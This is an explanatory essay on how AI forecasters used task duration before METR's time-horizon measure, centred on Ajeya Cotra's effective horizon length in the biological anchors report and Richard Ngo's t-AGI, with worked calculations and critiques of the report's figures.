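# Task duration in AI forecasting before measured time horizons: effective horizon length and t-AGI

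## Two ways of forecasting AI: by computation and by length of task

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on how long a job takes a person, or on how much work a machine in training must get through before anyone can tell whether it is improving. Three such concepts have shaped the field since 2020. *Effective horizon length* comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For a given training problem, it is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. A longer horizon makes training more expensive. *t-AGI* comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who devised it around 2021 and published it in 2023. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly a program that can do everything a person can do equally well. A t-AGI is a system that, on most cognitive tasks,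 beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. The *time horizon*, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025, measures how long people take to complete the tasks at which an AI agent (a model with the tools to act on a computer) succeeds 50% of the time. All three are expressed in units of time, so they are easy to confuse.

### Why test scores gave no date

Around 2020, researchers had plenty of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a score attached), and the scores were rising, but nobody could tell from them when AI would start to matter to the economy. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) list the reasons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper. Benchmark tasks are often artificial, with little economic value. Test builders often pick tasks because current models fail them, which skews any comparison with humans. Models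 also reach the top of each new test faster and faster, after which the scores are no longer informative. A test that suits GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is useless for a model from 2025, and vice versa.

Cotra had run into the same problem as a forecaster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she used the term "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" for extending a trend line through AI's past feats. She objected that the feats don't determine what the vertical axis should measure. One person counts the share of jobs that machines have taken over, gets 0.1%, and concludes that there are a thousand years to go. Another notes that machines can already see, hear, move and handle language, and concludes that putting these abilities together might take a couple of years. A third ranks progress by animal, from bees through fish and birds to primates. Cotra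 thought people who forecast this way were far too confident in their own axis, and she saw opinion dividing into two camps, one expecting AGI any day now and the other in perhaps seventy years.

### Forecasting by computation

One solution was to forecast a quantity with a unit, such as computation. Researchers measure the computation that goes into an AI system in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. According to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹. That is a billion times more, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

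Training takes so much computation because the system has to be run again and again. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a network that has to tell dogs from cats. Its developers feed it a million photographs, each labeled "dog" or "cat", and after each one the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. The photographs are the training data, and training on examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

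In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward based on the result, sometimes long afterwards, without being given the right answer. In Cotra's example, a program plays the strategy game StarCraft for ten minutes and is rewarded only at the end, based on whether it won. One such run, from start to result, is called an episode.

To compare learning from StarCraft with learning from text, Cotra counted in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of experience or data that a person would take in during one second, whatever the machine's speed. Epoch AI, a research group that summarised her work in 2022, repeats her illustration: people read three or four words a second, so a language model gets through one subjective second whenever it processes three or four words. If it processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in a second of clock time, it gets through a thousand subjective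 seconds. Ten subjective minutes of text contain about 2,000 words, and a model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback on every one of them, while the StarCraft program gets only one win or loss in ten subjective minutes.

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil forecast AGI by estimating the computing power of the human brain and asking when a machine of equal power would be cheap. According to Cotra, their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. She thought these dates were too early because they left out the computation needed to find a program to run on such a machine, which in machine learning means training. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), usually called the biological anchors report, tries to estimate how much computation that training would take. Cotra released it on 18 September 2020 and warned that it might well contain errors.

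She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Specifically, she meant a tenfold rise in the growth rate, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. One program or many could meet this definition, but for her estimate she imagined a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it would set off such growth. She asked how much computation it would take to train this model with the methods of 2020, and in what year a developer could afford to do it.

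The affordability half is mostly trend-following. According to Epoch AI, Cotra had the price of computation halving about every two and a half years and the efficiency of training methods doubling every two to three. Take a training run that costs a thousand times what anyone will spend. Ten halvings of the price cut the cost by a factor of 1,024, and that takes twenty-five years. If better methods also halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the wait shrinks to twelve and a half. At those rates, with budgets held flat, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement costs about four years of waiting. (Cotra had budgets growing too, which shortens it.)

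Four years per factor of ten adds up to a large difference when estimates of the computation needed are far apart, and Cotra told Filan that hers covered about 22 orders of magnitude. At the high end, Karnofsky estimated in 2021 that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

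Filan objected that if AI's own record gives so little evidence about dates, borrowing numbers from biology just adds false precision. Cotra answered that she did not consider every date between one year and a thousand years away equally likely; her own range was more like ten to eighty years. She added that biology at least turned an endless argument about axes into something closer to measurement. This is a good defence of having a unit but a weaker defence of the particular numbers, since the result depends heavily on how much weight each biological comparison gets, and Cotra herself called the choice of weights the most subjective part of the exercise.

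Effective horizon length affects the estimate of how much computation training requires. A bigger network needs more data points, and the horizon length is how long each one takes. A data point could be a word, a ten-minute game, or an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer. Cotra ranked horizon length second in importance among her inputs, after the computing power of the brain.

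### Describing a system by the human tasks it can do

The other approach was to leave computation aside and describe what a system can do in terms anyone can picture. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposed placing systems on a scale, from those that beat experts who get one second to those that beat experts who get a year, instead of treating AGI as a line that a system either has or has not crossed. Ngo posted this on 4 May 2023, but had worked it out two years earlier without sharing it widely. He acknowledged a selection effect, because nobody would have seen the idea if he had changed his mind in between.

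Ngo's t-AGI scale draws partly on Cotra's biological anchors report. He gives several reasons for expecting long tasks to be hard for machines, and cites her report for one of them, that training a network to work over long periods takes much more computation. He also thought that staying coherent over time is difficult, even for people, and that the longer a language model runs, the further it strays from anything in its training data. So t-AGI does not depend entirely on the biological anchors report being right.

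Ngo did not offer a procedure for placing a given system on the scale. METR supplied one for a narrower question. Its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at two seconds and o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 110 minutes.

### One eight-hour job

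One of METR's test tasks shows how much the notions differ. A programmer has to write custom code for a graphics chip to speed up a tool that tests trades on past market data, aiming for a thirtyfold gain without breaking any of the tool's functions. METR rates this as eight hours of work for a person.

METR labels each task with a length, such as eight hours, and measures how often a given agent succeeds at tasks with that label. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours would succeed at about half of the eight-hour tasks. With a horizon of 110 minutes, o3 is predicted to succeed at fewer than half of them. The time the agent itself takes is not part of the measure.

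In Ngo's scheme, the eight-hour limit applies only to the human competitors. An 8-hour AGI would have to do better on most cognitive tasks than most experts can in a working day. Winning at graphics-chip programming would do little to qualify a system if it lost to people at negotiating a business deal or reviewing a scientific paper. In the discussion under his post, Ngo said the whole point was to compare what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

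The eight hours may not affect the effective horizon length. If a developer trains a model to predict, word by word, code that programmers have already written, feedback comes with every word and the horizon is about a second or less. The developer could instead have the model attempt the entire job and measure the finished tool's speed once, at the end. If the attempt involves as much material as a person's would, each round of feedback takes 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 subjective seconds, more than four orders of magnitude above a one-second horizon. Rewards along the way, such as one for each piece of code that compiles, would shorten the horizon. Random variation in the results would lengthen it, because a single run would no longer show whether a change to the model had helped.

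Cotra expected the data needed for training to rise in proportion to the effective horizon length. If so, at the rates in the earlier example, lengthening it from one second to eight hours delays the date when training becomes affordable by about eighteen years. The definition still allows both training methods to produce models that do the job equally well. Two agents can therefore have the same time horizon even if the effective horizon lengths of their training problems differ by a factor of ten thousand.

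### Whom METR credits

METR published its results on 19 March 2025. In their related work section, Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing human time as the measure of AI capabilities, and add that Carlsmith and Cotra discussed similar concepts. The forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario give a similar history in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. They call Cotra's report the first discussion of horizons they know of, but note that her definition differs from theirs, which comes more directly from Ngo.

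In METR's appendix, Kwa and colleagues go further than in the main text, writing that Carlsmith and Cotra developed the biological anchors framework and related training computation to the effective horizon length of the tasks that AI must do to transform the economy. This loose phrasing matters because it attaches the horizon to the task, while Cotra's definition attaches it to the training problem. The graphics-chip job, for example, has no effective horizon length until somebody decides how to train a model for it.

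The credit to Carlsmith is looser still. The work in METR's reference list is his study of the brain's computing power, and its main result is a rate: he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. Some of his examples of tasks do have time limits. They include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, answering a set of Putnam competition problems in mathematics within six hours, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. These resemble entries on the scale Ngo proposed three years later, but Carlsmith uses them only to illustrate the kind of performance he means, and remarks that little in the study depends on their details. He leaves the question of when anyone could afford to train such a system to Cotra, whose investigation, he says,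 draws on his analysis. She could use his figure to estimate roughly how much computation a brain-sized model would use in each subjective second, but she had to estimate for herself how many subjective seconds each lesson would take.

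## Effective horizon length in the biological anchors report

The amount of training a transformative model needs, measured in subjective seconds, depends partly on the effective horizon length. Cotra defines this as the average amount of data it takes to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model improves it.

Training consists of an enormous number of such changes. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, a program uses each batch of examples to calculate which way to adjust every parameter. If every example is a whole game, each adjustment takes at least as much computation as playing one game.

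Forecasters at the AI Futures Project quote the definition in full, along with Cotra's list of reasons why the horizon can differ by orders of magnitude between problems. One is how often the model gets accurate feedback on its work, and how good the substitutes are. A chess program that learns only whether it won gets accurate feedback once per game. Its developers could also reward it for capturing pieces, but this proxy is biased, since good players sometimes sacrifice pieces to win. Consequences can also be delayed, and a weak opening move might do no harm until thirty moves later. Chance lengthens the horizon too. A better betting strategy at poker still loses many hands, so it takes many hands to show that it is better. Finally, some inputs are very rare but very important. If a change to a driving program affects only what it does when a child runs into the road, hundreds of hours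 of ordinary driving will not show whether the change was an improvement.

Cotra thought that reinforcement learning problems tend to have longer horizons than supervised learning problems, though horizons vary a lot within both kinds. In Epoch AI's example of a short horizon, a model judging whether a statement is true or false might have a horizon as long as the statement. At three or four words a second, a twenty-word statement takes about six subjective seconds.

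### The formula for training computation

The report's full title is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, TAI being short for transformative AI. In its third part, Cotra (2020) estimates the computation needed for training as a product of three terms:

Training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per horizon. KPᵅ is the number of horizons, or data points, the model has to get through, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and the record of existing models. Multiplying FLOP per second by seconds per horizon and by the number of horizons gives a total in FLOP.

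Cotra's central value of F for a transformative model was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. She told Filan in 2021 that the things people build tend to be worse than what evolution produces (cameras are bulkier than eyes and have fewer megapixels), so she added a couple of orders of magnitude. She then subtracted one because a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does.

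Cotra estimated P from F. A typical neural network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time an input passes through it. She guessed that a transformative model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

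The exponent α determines how fast the amount of data needed grows with the size of the model. Cotra's central estimate was 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. A model ten times larger uses ten times as much computation per subjective second and needs about six times as much data, so training it takes about 63 times as much computation. Training computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, so a tenfold longer horizon multiplies it by ten. (*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes an attempt to test this multiplier.) But Cotra considered every value of H from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty for models of this kind.

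Only part of her forecast depends on H. She considered six hypotheses about how much computation training would take, each tied to a biological quantity. The three neural network hypotheses use the formula unchanged and differ only in the horizon. The genome hypothesis also uses the formula but sets P to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The remaining two do not use a horizon. One starts from the computation a brain performs while a child grows into a fully productive adult, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The other adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

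### A worked example: learning a new video game

Cotra applied the formula to learning an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, which no model could do in 2020. This takes meta-learning, which is training that enables a model to learn new skills quickly by itself. Ordinary training is very slow by comparison. Professional StarCraft players generally need a few years to reach their level, whereas the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play.

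Cotra assumed a horizon of one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. A person needs several hours to get good at a new game, so it would take at least an hour of play to see whether one version of the model learns better than another. Mice can learn complex behaviours, and a mouse brain has about 10¹² synapses, so she guessed that a model between a bee and a mouse in size would be enough. She gave it 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

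The number of parameters raised to the power 0.8 is about 3.8 × 10⁷. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points, each an hour of play, for a total of more than seven million subjective years. That is 2.3 × 10¹⁴ seconds, so at 10¹¹ FLOP per second the training run requires 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra rounds to 2 × 10²⁵. The run would cost about $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price she called optimistic for 2020.

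The report misprints the number of parameters in her calculation as 10¹¹, which is the value of F. Using the printed figure gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of about $4 billion, but the result she states is correct for 3 × 10⁹ parameters.

The horizon accounts for nearly all of the expense. With the same model and number of data points, but a horizon of one second, training would cost about $65,000. Cotra concluded that it was no surprise nobody had trained a program to learn video games quickly, since one isn't worth $200 million to anyone. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't test the formula, because nobody had spent the money to try. It was also possible that the methods of 2020 could not have produced this ability at any price.

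Cotra did draw some evidence from the example against the genome hypothesis, in which the number of data points depends on the size of the genome instead of the size of the network. A mouse genome holds about as much information as a human one, so with one data point per byte the model would need 7.5 × 10⁸ hours of play. Cotra estimated that this would cost $2.25 million (her inputs multiply to $2.7 million), which several laboratories could easily have afforded. Researchers had already made various attempts at meta-learning, and she took their lack of success as substantial evidence that training could not be so cheap.

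### Short, medium and long horizons

Cotra could not determine H precisely, so she divided its possible values into three bands, in her words "somewhat arbitrarily". Within each band she spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100 seconds.

| Band | Effective horizon length (subjective time) | Midpoint | Median training computation | Weight |
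|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10⁶ seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds (32 years) | 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The bottom of the short band is close to the shortest horizons in use in 2020, such as those for predicting the next word. The top of the long band is longer than human ancestors took to grow up and have children, which is roughly the delay before feedback in evolution. As an example of a horizon in the long band, Cotra imagined a model that works on a theorem or a novel for a few subjective years before a person judges the result. For training to finish in a practical amount of time, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human, completing those years of work in perhaps a few hours.

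Another misprint in the report's text gives the lower end of the long band as 8.8 subjective hours, which is the midpoint of the medium band. Cotra writes that all three bands span three orders of magnitude and that the long one has a median of about a year, and both statements are true only if the long band starts at 10⁶ seconds. If it started at 8.8 hours, the median would be about two months.

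All the compute estimates in the table assume 2020 methods. At the price in the video-game example, even the median for the short band would cost $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy.

Putting Cotra's central values into the formula does not give exactly her medians. With F = 10¹⁶, P = 3 × 10¹⁴, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, and each subjective second of horizon adds 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A horizon of 8.8 hours therefore requires 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, about seven times the figure in the table. But Cotra combined probability distributions for the factors, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. A factor of seven is also small compared with the spread of her estimates.

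Cotra's medians are about 3,000 times apart, although the midpoints of the bands are 1,000 times apart. Scaling the medium band's median by 1,000 in each direction would give 3 × 10³¹ for the short band and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long band. She gives 10³¹ and 10³⁸, while Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² and 10³⁷. Each of these figures is about half an order of magnitude from the calculated value, so rounding probably explains the disagreement.

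It can't explain the disagreement over the weights. A weight is the probability that the workable way to train a transformative model with the least computation would take about as much as the hypothesis predicts. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short band and 20% for the long one. The table has these the other way round, and its figures come from the end of the third part of Cotra's report. Cotra may have changed her mind between drafts; when she released the report, she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux. Either way, the three bands together get 65%. The genome hypothesis gets 10%, the one based on a human lifetime 5% and the one based on evolution 10%. The last 10% is for the possibility that training would take more computation than any of them predicts.

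Cotra got the 15% for long horizons by subtraction. She first estimated about an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work. She then gave 5% to the lifetime hypothesis, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome hypothesis and 30% to medium horizons, which left 15%. That figure understates the weight of long horizons in her forecast, because the genome hypothesis also assumes a horizon of between one and 32 years. Together, the two hypotheses have 25%, more than the 20% for short horizons.

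Cotra gave the medium band the largest weight because she started from a horizon of several months or more and expected researchers to find ways to shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude, but not by five or six. She thought these methods would take time to develop and that a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time, but she kept her weights constant.

A long horizon doesn't always require more compute. The genome hypothesis has an average horizon of about five subjective years, but its median training compute is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a tenth of the median for the medium band. It has 400,000 times fewer parameters than the medium band, so it needs far fewer data points.

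### Averaging over skills with different horizons

The formula uses a single number for H, but most jobs involve skills that play out over very different lengths of time, so H has to be some sort of average. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model has to get the grammar right within a sentence and keep a character's name the same throughout a novel.

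Cotra illustrates the averaging with an imaginary agent that has a complicated body and must learn to move it. If it keeps going left for 10,000 time steps it gets a reward of 1, and for anything else it gets nothing. Learning how to move at all is very difficult, but the agent can tell almost at once whether it is doing better, so the horizon is about one step. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but what it has to learn is trivial: keep going left. If the agent needs N examples to learn to move and M examples to learn the direction, the average horizon might be something like

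(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million examples of moving and a hundred of choosing a direction, the average is about two steps. If the numbers of examples were equal, the average would be about 5,000 steps.

Cotra thought something like this had happened with OpenAI's program for playing Dota, a team combat game. A game lasts about twenty minutes, but the program became very strong with a horizon of only about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough to win. But she wasn't sure how closely the imaginary agent resembles real training, because it is hard to say what share of a network's capacity goes to any one skill, or whether it makes sense to divide capacity that way.

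The people Cotra talked to held three views of how the averaging would turn out for a transformative model. Some expected short horizons to dominate. They thought nearly all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next, where feedback is constant. In their view, a model that does this well will need very little extra training to do everything else.

Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the training would have to consist of very long examples, above all examples of learning a complex skill over months or years. The average is then at least that share times the length of the long examples. If 1% of the examples last a subjective year, H is at least three and a half days, and if 10% do, it is more than a month. So someone with this view could still end up in the medium band. The longest examples also account for nearly all of the average if the data are spread evenly over orders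 of magnitude. With a tenth of the examples at each of ten lengths, from one second to 10⁹ seconds, each ten times the last, the average is 3.5 years. Cotra suggests that the genome hypothesis could be a version of this view too, with the amount of information in the genome as a guess at how many of the long examples are needed.

On the remaining view, short skills carry over to longer ones, but only in part, so that the number of examples shrinks as they get longer. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. Take the same ten lengths again, and let the longest have whatever remains at the end. The average is then

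H = q + q(1 − q) × 10 + q(1 − q)² × 10² + … + q(1 − q)⁸ × 10⁸ + (1 − q)⁹ × 10⁹

For q = 0.2, the first nine terms come to about 4 million seconds and the last to 134 million, for a total of 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. For q = 0.8, the first nine come to 409 seconds and the last to 512, for a total of 921 seconds, or 15 minutes. Cotra reports these two cases. At q = 0.5, the average is 25 days.

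The result is so sensitive because the examples get longer faster than they get rarer. Each step multiplies the length by ten and the number of examples by 1 − q, so as long as q is below 0.9, each step adds more to the average than the one before. At q = 0.8, only one example in two million lasts 32 years, but those examples make up more than half of the average. With the 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points in the earlier calculation, there would be over 300 million of them. Nobody in 2020 could measure q, so this view is more useful for explaining why people disagreed than for settling the disagreement.

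Cotra says she initially leaned towards the view that long horizons would dominate, but ended up very unsure. She thought different intuitions on this question were a large part of why the people she had talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

### Does the definition fit the formula?

Cotra measures effective horizon length in seconds, although its definition describes an amount of data, which suggests words or bits. The formula then requires seconds per data point. Each of these steps involves an assumption.

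Converting data into subjective seconds requires an assumption about how fast a person would take the data in. This is easy enough for text or film, but much less clear for data that no human reads, such as a stream of ten thousand share prices at once. For an existing model, the choice doesn't affect the product of F and H. If a subjective second of text contains eight words instead of four, an example has half as many seconds, but the model performs twice as many FLOP in each. The choice does matter for the transformative model, because Cotra took F from the brain rather than from an actual network. Doubling the number of words per second therefore halves the computation per word, and so halves the computation needed to train on a given text.

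The step from seconds to seconds per data point is more troublesome. In the formula, one horizon counts as one data point. But a single word of text gives almost no evidence of whether a small change to a language model was an improvement. To tell with any confidence, one would have to average over a great deal of text, so on a literal reading of the definition, even next-word prediction has a long horizon. Cotra nevertheless put it at around a second. In practice, she used the time a model has to work before it gets feedback. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* similarly describes horizon length as the length of the feedback loops involved in learning a task, which is less than a second for balancing a pole on one's hand and months or years for running a company.

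The formula still works if H is treated as a comparison between problems. Demanding more confidence would lengthen every problem's horizon, by about the same factor if the problems are otherwise alike. Cotra estimated K from existing models, and if she had measured their horizons by the stricter standard, K would have been smaller by that factor. The confidence level then cancels out, and H only needs to capture how many times more experience a new problem needs for each lesson than the problems she used to estimate K, though the definition is a roundabout way to express that ratio.

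In the 2021 interview, Cotra described the horizon more simply, as what counts as one data point. Filan asked whether it was just a measure of noise, meaning how unreliable the feedback from each example is. She thought the two were related but different. If a model labelling photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, gets feedback on only a random half of its answers, it will need more photographs, but it can process them in parallel because no answer depends on the one before. When the task is making a pot of coffee, the feedback at the end may be perfectly clear, but the model has to walk to the kitchen, put the coffee on, wait for it and pour it, in that order, before it gets any feedback.

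Filan pressed her on why it should matter whether the work happens in parallel or in sequence if the aim is only to add up computation. Cotra answered that she was willing to assume future problems would be about as noisy as the ones from which she had estimated her constants, but not that their horizons would be similar, because horizons were already getting longer. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 were set to optimize over roughly the next 7 seconds. By 2020, as she recalled in the interview, the programs for Dota and StarCraft were optimizing over the next 5 to 10 minutes.

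This concept is narrower than her 2020 definition, in which noisy feedback and chance also lengthen a horizon. It is also easier to use in the formula, because K already includes the ordinary noise of existing problems. A forecaster who uses the 2020 definition and raises H because results are noisy has to make sure that K doesn't include the same noise, or the noise will raise the estimate twice.

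## Whether powerful AI needs training on long tasks

How long the horizon has to be depends largely on whether a transformative model must be able to learn new things the way people do. Cotra argued in 2020 that it probably must, and that this could push the effective horizon length up to months or years. Her argument has five steps:

1. A transformative model has to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.
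2. Gradient descent is much less efficient than a person at learning, and isn't improving fast.
3. So developers will need meta-learning: they will have to use gradient descent to find a model that has a better way of learning inside it.
4. People learn efficiently because evolution selected for it over a great many generations, which typically lasted months or years.
5. So it could take months or years of subjective time to tell which of two similar models is the better learner.

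Cotra thought the model would have to learn like a person because of how much she required it to do. To make the economy grow ten times faster, a single model released in 2020 would have to take over a wide range of jobs, or speed up research so much that some other technology could transform the economy within a couple of years. To take over jobs, it would need to learn new skills at work about as fast as the people it replaced. To speed up research that much, it would have to master new fields with very little help, since human scientists couldn't keep up.

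The training results available in 2020 supported Cotra's view that gradient descent learns inefficiently. Like AlphaStar, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed far more practice than a person. It trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3,000 years of reading, and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Cotra suspected that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information implies, whereas gradient descent applies the same kind of adjustment to every example. Researchers had used the method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that anyone would soon write a learning algorithm by hand that came close to human efficiency.

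Dogs can learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep, and circus animals learn complicated routines over weeks. Cotra took this as evidence that natural selection had been improving brains' ability to learn for hundreds of millions of generations. She used only the length of a generation from evolution, and called it a naive default. The hypothesis that training would take as much computation as evolution is a separate one in her report.

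She also sketched what such training might look like. Several copies of a model would compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world for years of subjective time, and the training procedure would then favour whatever earned the most reward over the whole period. The hope is that competition between increasingly clever rivals would make them more intelligent in general, as may have happened among human ancestors. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, with teams of programs that played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them.

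The argument is weakest where it infers the length of a training example from the length of a generation. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so it doesn't favor a mouse that learns well until that mouse has offspring. A developer can test learning directly, by giving a model something new to learn and checking the result. Cotra assumed this kind of test in her video-game example, with a horizon of one hour rather than a mouse's lifetime. By 2022 she described the horizon for meta-learning as roughly the time a person needs to learn the average skill in the training set, unless someone finds a clever trick. That could still be months for a profession, but only hours for a game.

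### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra raised most of the objections herself. One is that a model can get immediate feedback on work whose value shows only later, if someone already knows what good work looks like. Small children brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could find out for themselves what happens if they don't. Developers can likewise have people rate a model's actions as it works, or train it to imitate experts. This helps most when judging an action is easier to learn than performing it. A small model can then learn to judge from limited human feedback and score a much larger model's work a huge number of times. The method is less promising when even experts don't know which early steps will lead to success.

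Another possibility is to build long reasoning out of short steps. Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain why. For example, the offer may be good because the company isn't worth much more, and it may not be worth more because there is no obvious way to attract new users. A model could learn to take single steps of this kind, string many together to reach a decision, and then learn to produce the decision directly. This can turn a decision with long and complicated reasons into a short-horizon training problem. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi, learned in a similar way. It searched through many possible continuations before choosing a move, and its network then learned to predict the outcome of the search.

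Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on sums with more and more digits would eventually get sums of any length right, because the simplest way to do well on all of them is to learn the rules of arithmetic. People are another encouraging example, since they can work towards goals more than a generation away, even though the feedback that shaped their brains came sooner than that.

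Some long-range skills may be simple enough to learn from a few long examples, as with the imaginary agent that only has to keep going left. Cotra thought the Dota program had won 20-minute games with a two-minute horizon for much the same reason. How much this helps depends on the job. Brilliant tactics can make up for mediocre strategy in Dota, but a scientist who runs every experiment perfectly and spends five years on the wrong questions achieves little.

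Plenty of valuable work also comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company, decides whether to invest and moves on to the next one, and parts of law, medicine and consulting are similar. A model that did these parts very well could be worth a lot even if it couldn't maintain a professional relationship for years. Sometimes the consequences take a long time to appear but the model only has to act at the beginning. Simulating the consequences should take much less computation than running the model, so this shortens the horizon for the purposes of Cotra's formula. (If they can only play out in the real world, though, the developer still has to wait for them.)

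Cotra thought that models with short horizons could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people did in 2020. For customer service, she proposed training a model on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, and finally by reinforcement learning from ratings of its answers. The horizon would be no longer than a call, and probably much shorter, since much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English. This is consistent with her argument about transformative models, because automating 5% of work would not make the economy grow ten times faster.

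She thought developers could combine these methods. For work that naturally takes hours or days, they might rely on skills learned on five-minute tasks to carry over to most of it, and use human feedback for the rest. People could fill in for the model where it was still weak. She found it more plausible that this would reduce the horizon to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

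### How much pretraining could save

The reply that turned out to matter most is that a model could do nearly all its learning in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large amount of cheap data and usually consists of predicting the next word. Developers would then need only a few long examples to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on the task they care about, and the average horizon would stay short.

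Someone commenting on Cotra's report tried to estimate the saving, using a formula from the paper *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. Researchers had found it by pretraining models on text and then fine-tuning them to write code:

T = 19,000 × D⁰·¹⁸ × N⁰·³⁸

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and T is the amount of extra fine-tuning data a model would need to perform as well without pretraining. The commenter assumed that the same formula holds for a transformative model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and that such a model needs 10¹³ data points in total. The commenter also assumed that the long task has a horizon ten million times longer than that of the pretraining task, so training on the long task from scratch would require ten million times as much computation as training on the pretraining task.

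According to the formula, larger models benefit more from pretraining, so the commenter calculated which model size would minimize total computation. The best size was 1,163 times larger, and a model of that size would need about 3 × 10¹¹ long examples instead of 10¹³. The whole process would take 600,000 times the computation of the original short-task run, which is about a sixteenth of what training from scratch would take.

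However, the calculation leaves out much of the computation needed for fine-tuning. A model 1,163 times larger performs about 1,163 times as many FLOP on every long example, and the commenter counted this increase for pretraining but not for fine-tuning. When fine-tuning is corrected, the plan takes over 30 times more computation than training from scratch. On these assumptions, no increase in model size reduces the total computation. Pretraining a model of the original size would still help, but it would reduce the number of long examples needed by only about an eighth.

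The formula is a poor guide here, so its unfavorable result is only weak evidence against the pretraining reply. The commenter called the exercise "super bogus" and pointed out that other values for the constants could completely change the result. Researchers measured the rule on the step from text to code, with far smaller models, and there is no particular reason it should hold for the step from predicting text to running a research project.

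### A disagreement of seven orders of magnitude

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, quantified the disagreement. He thought training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, because developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then do some fine-tuning on longer ones. He believed that Cotra and others who expected a later date had something like 10³⁶ FLOP in mind, because they thought a model would need a lot of long-horizon training to become good at long tasks. At the rates of progress in Cotra's report, and with flat budgets, closing that ten-million-fold gap would take about 28 years.

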